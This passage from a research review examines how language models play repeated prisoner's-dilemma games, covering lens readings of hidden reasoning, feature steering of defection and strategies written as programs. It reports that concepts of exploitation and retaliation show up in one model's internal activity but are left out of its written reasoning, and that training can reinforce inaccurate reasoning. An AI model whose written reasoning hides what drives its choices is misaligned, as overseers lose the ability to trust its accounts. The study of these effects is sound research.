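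The model could have recovered that evidence while giving up few points. With these payoffs and a 70% chance of continuing, cooperating once to see whether the opponent responds is better than defecting forever if there is more than a 21% chance that the opponent is playing tit-for-tat. A mistake after mutual cooperation matters much less, because continuing to cooperate with tit-for-tat is then worth 10 points in expectation, and defecting once before returning to cooperation is worth 9.9.

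### Concepts that never reach the text

The written reasoning also left things out. In 74% of rounds, words about exploitation appeared in the lens readings but never in the text. The same was true of words about punishment and retaliation in 71% of rounds. In one round against tit-for-tat, "exploit" and its variants appeared in the readings 605 tokens (words or parts of words) before the model wrote any of them.

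This standard is easy to meet, because a word counts if it ranks among the top 20 at a single point in a long text. Tirapongprasert and colleagues' comparison between opponents is more informative. They split each text into 40 parts and found words about exploitation in 14% of the parts against an opponent that always defected, 23% against one that always cooperated, and 25% against a random one. Words about punishment were more common against tit-for-tat and grim trigger than against the two constant opponents, but most common against the random opponent, which never punishes anything. The readings seem to depend on how threatening the opponent's record looks rather than on whether it retaliates.

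A transcript that leaves out such concepts is an incomplete explanation at best. But the lens, like a probe, can't show that the model's choice depends on them. Tirapongprasert and colleagues suggest removing these concepts from the network's activity at the point where the belief settles, to see whether the model would then reconsider.

### Changing the choice from inside

Chojnacki carried out this kind of intervention on smaller models. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activity as a combination of a few features chosen from many thousands. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts in which it is active. To steer the model, they add or subtract a feature's direction in one layer and let the rest of the network run as usual.

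Chojnacki tested how steering changed the fourth move of a game for each of the 64 possible histories of the first three rounds. Without steering, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters defected about 70% of the time. Adding a feature related to good and bad faith lowered the average defection probability to 47%, a drop of about 23 percentage points, while subtracting it raised the probability to 75%. Chojnacki reports a reduction of 28 points, which is the difference between adding and subtracting the feature.

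In Gemma with 2 billion parameters, a feature related to sacrifice had a larger effect: the model defected 22% of the time when the feature was added and 69% when it was subtracted. The prompt called the two actions "green" and "blue", and features for those colour words also changed the choice. A feature can therefore have a large effect by making one answer word more likely, without changing any strategy.

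Steering a feature for trust barely changed the defection rate, which was 47% in one direction and 50% in the other. Trust could still play a part in the model's choice, because that feature wasn't active on the game's prompt before steering, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) notes that an autoencoder isn't guaranteed to find all of a model's features.

An average over histories also can't show whether a steered agent would keep a partner cooperating. Suppose a model cooperates 50% of the time after its co-player cooperates and 20% of the time after its co-player defects. If steering raises both rates by 25 points, the agent cooperates more, but its reciprocity, the gap between the two rates, is still 0.3. That is below the 1/3 needed for a learning partner to keep cooperating in the usual game. The partner would learn to defect, and would gain more from defecting than it would have before the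 steering.

### Strategies that the model writes as programs

Researchers can avoid much of this work by having the model commit to a strategy in advance. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to describe a strategy in words and then translate it into a program. The prompt asked for either a selfish or a collective attitude. They collected 9,216 programs for three group dilemmas and ran each through all 5,461 histories that three other players could produce in a seven-round game. This covers each program's replies in situations that would never arise in ordinary play.

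The program determines how the agent will play, so a developer can inspect it before using it. The description in words is a less reliable guide, because Willis and colleagues kept any program that ran, even if its strategic logic was faulty. The program also isn't evidence of how the same model would play if it chose each move itself.

Being able to read the strategies didn't prevent bad outcomes. Willis and colleagues simulated users who copied the model and attitude of higher earners. In larger groups, selfish strategies became dominant and total payoffs fell. The users chose among finished strategies, so this process is closer to the evolutionary simulations described earlier than to a model learning by self-play.

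### Which models the evidence covers

| Study | Models | What the researchers did with them |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia Segura and colleagues | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | Trained them on the game |
| Piche and colleagues | Qwen, Llama and Gemma, 4 to 8 billion | Trained them on the game |
| Piche and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 nano | Used them as frozen partners |
| Chojnacki | Gemma, Gemma 2 and Llama 3, 2 to 8 billion | Prompted and steered them |
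| Tirapongprasert and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 14 billion | Prompted it and analysed its reasoning |
| Huynh and colleagues | Qwen3-235B and four commercial models | Prompted them |
| Willis and colleagues | Three commercial models | Had them write programs |

The models that drifted toward defection under training in these studies had 2 to 8 billion parameters. The results for larger models show only how they play when prompted or how a smaller learner can exploit them. A larger model might reciprocate more strongly at the start of training, which would help it, but the naive update would still not account for how the model affects its partner's learning.

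The reasoning study can't explain the drift, because its model never trained by self-play on the game and its opponents never learned. Its account of mistaken beliefs applies to single decisions by a model with fixed parameters. Self-play training could also change how far the written reasoning can be trusted. Piche and colleagues' update gives every token in a turn the same credit, so if an agent reasons in writing before it moves, training reinforces whatever reasoning came before a high return, whether or not it was accurate.

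Researchers could study the drift by saving copies of a model at intervals during self-play and applying the same methods to each copy. Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters would be a convenient first model because Garcia Segura and colleagues have trained it on the dilemma and Chojnacki has steered a model of the same family and size. Researchers could give each copy five prompts to see whether the model stops returning cooperation before it stops offering it, then use steering to test which features that change depends on.
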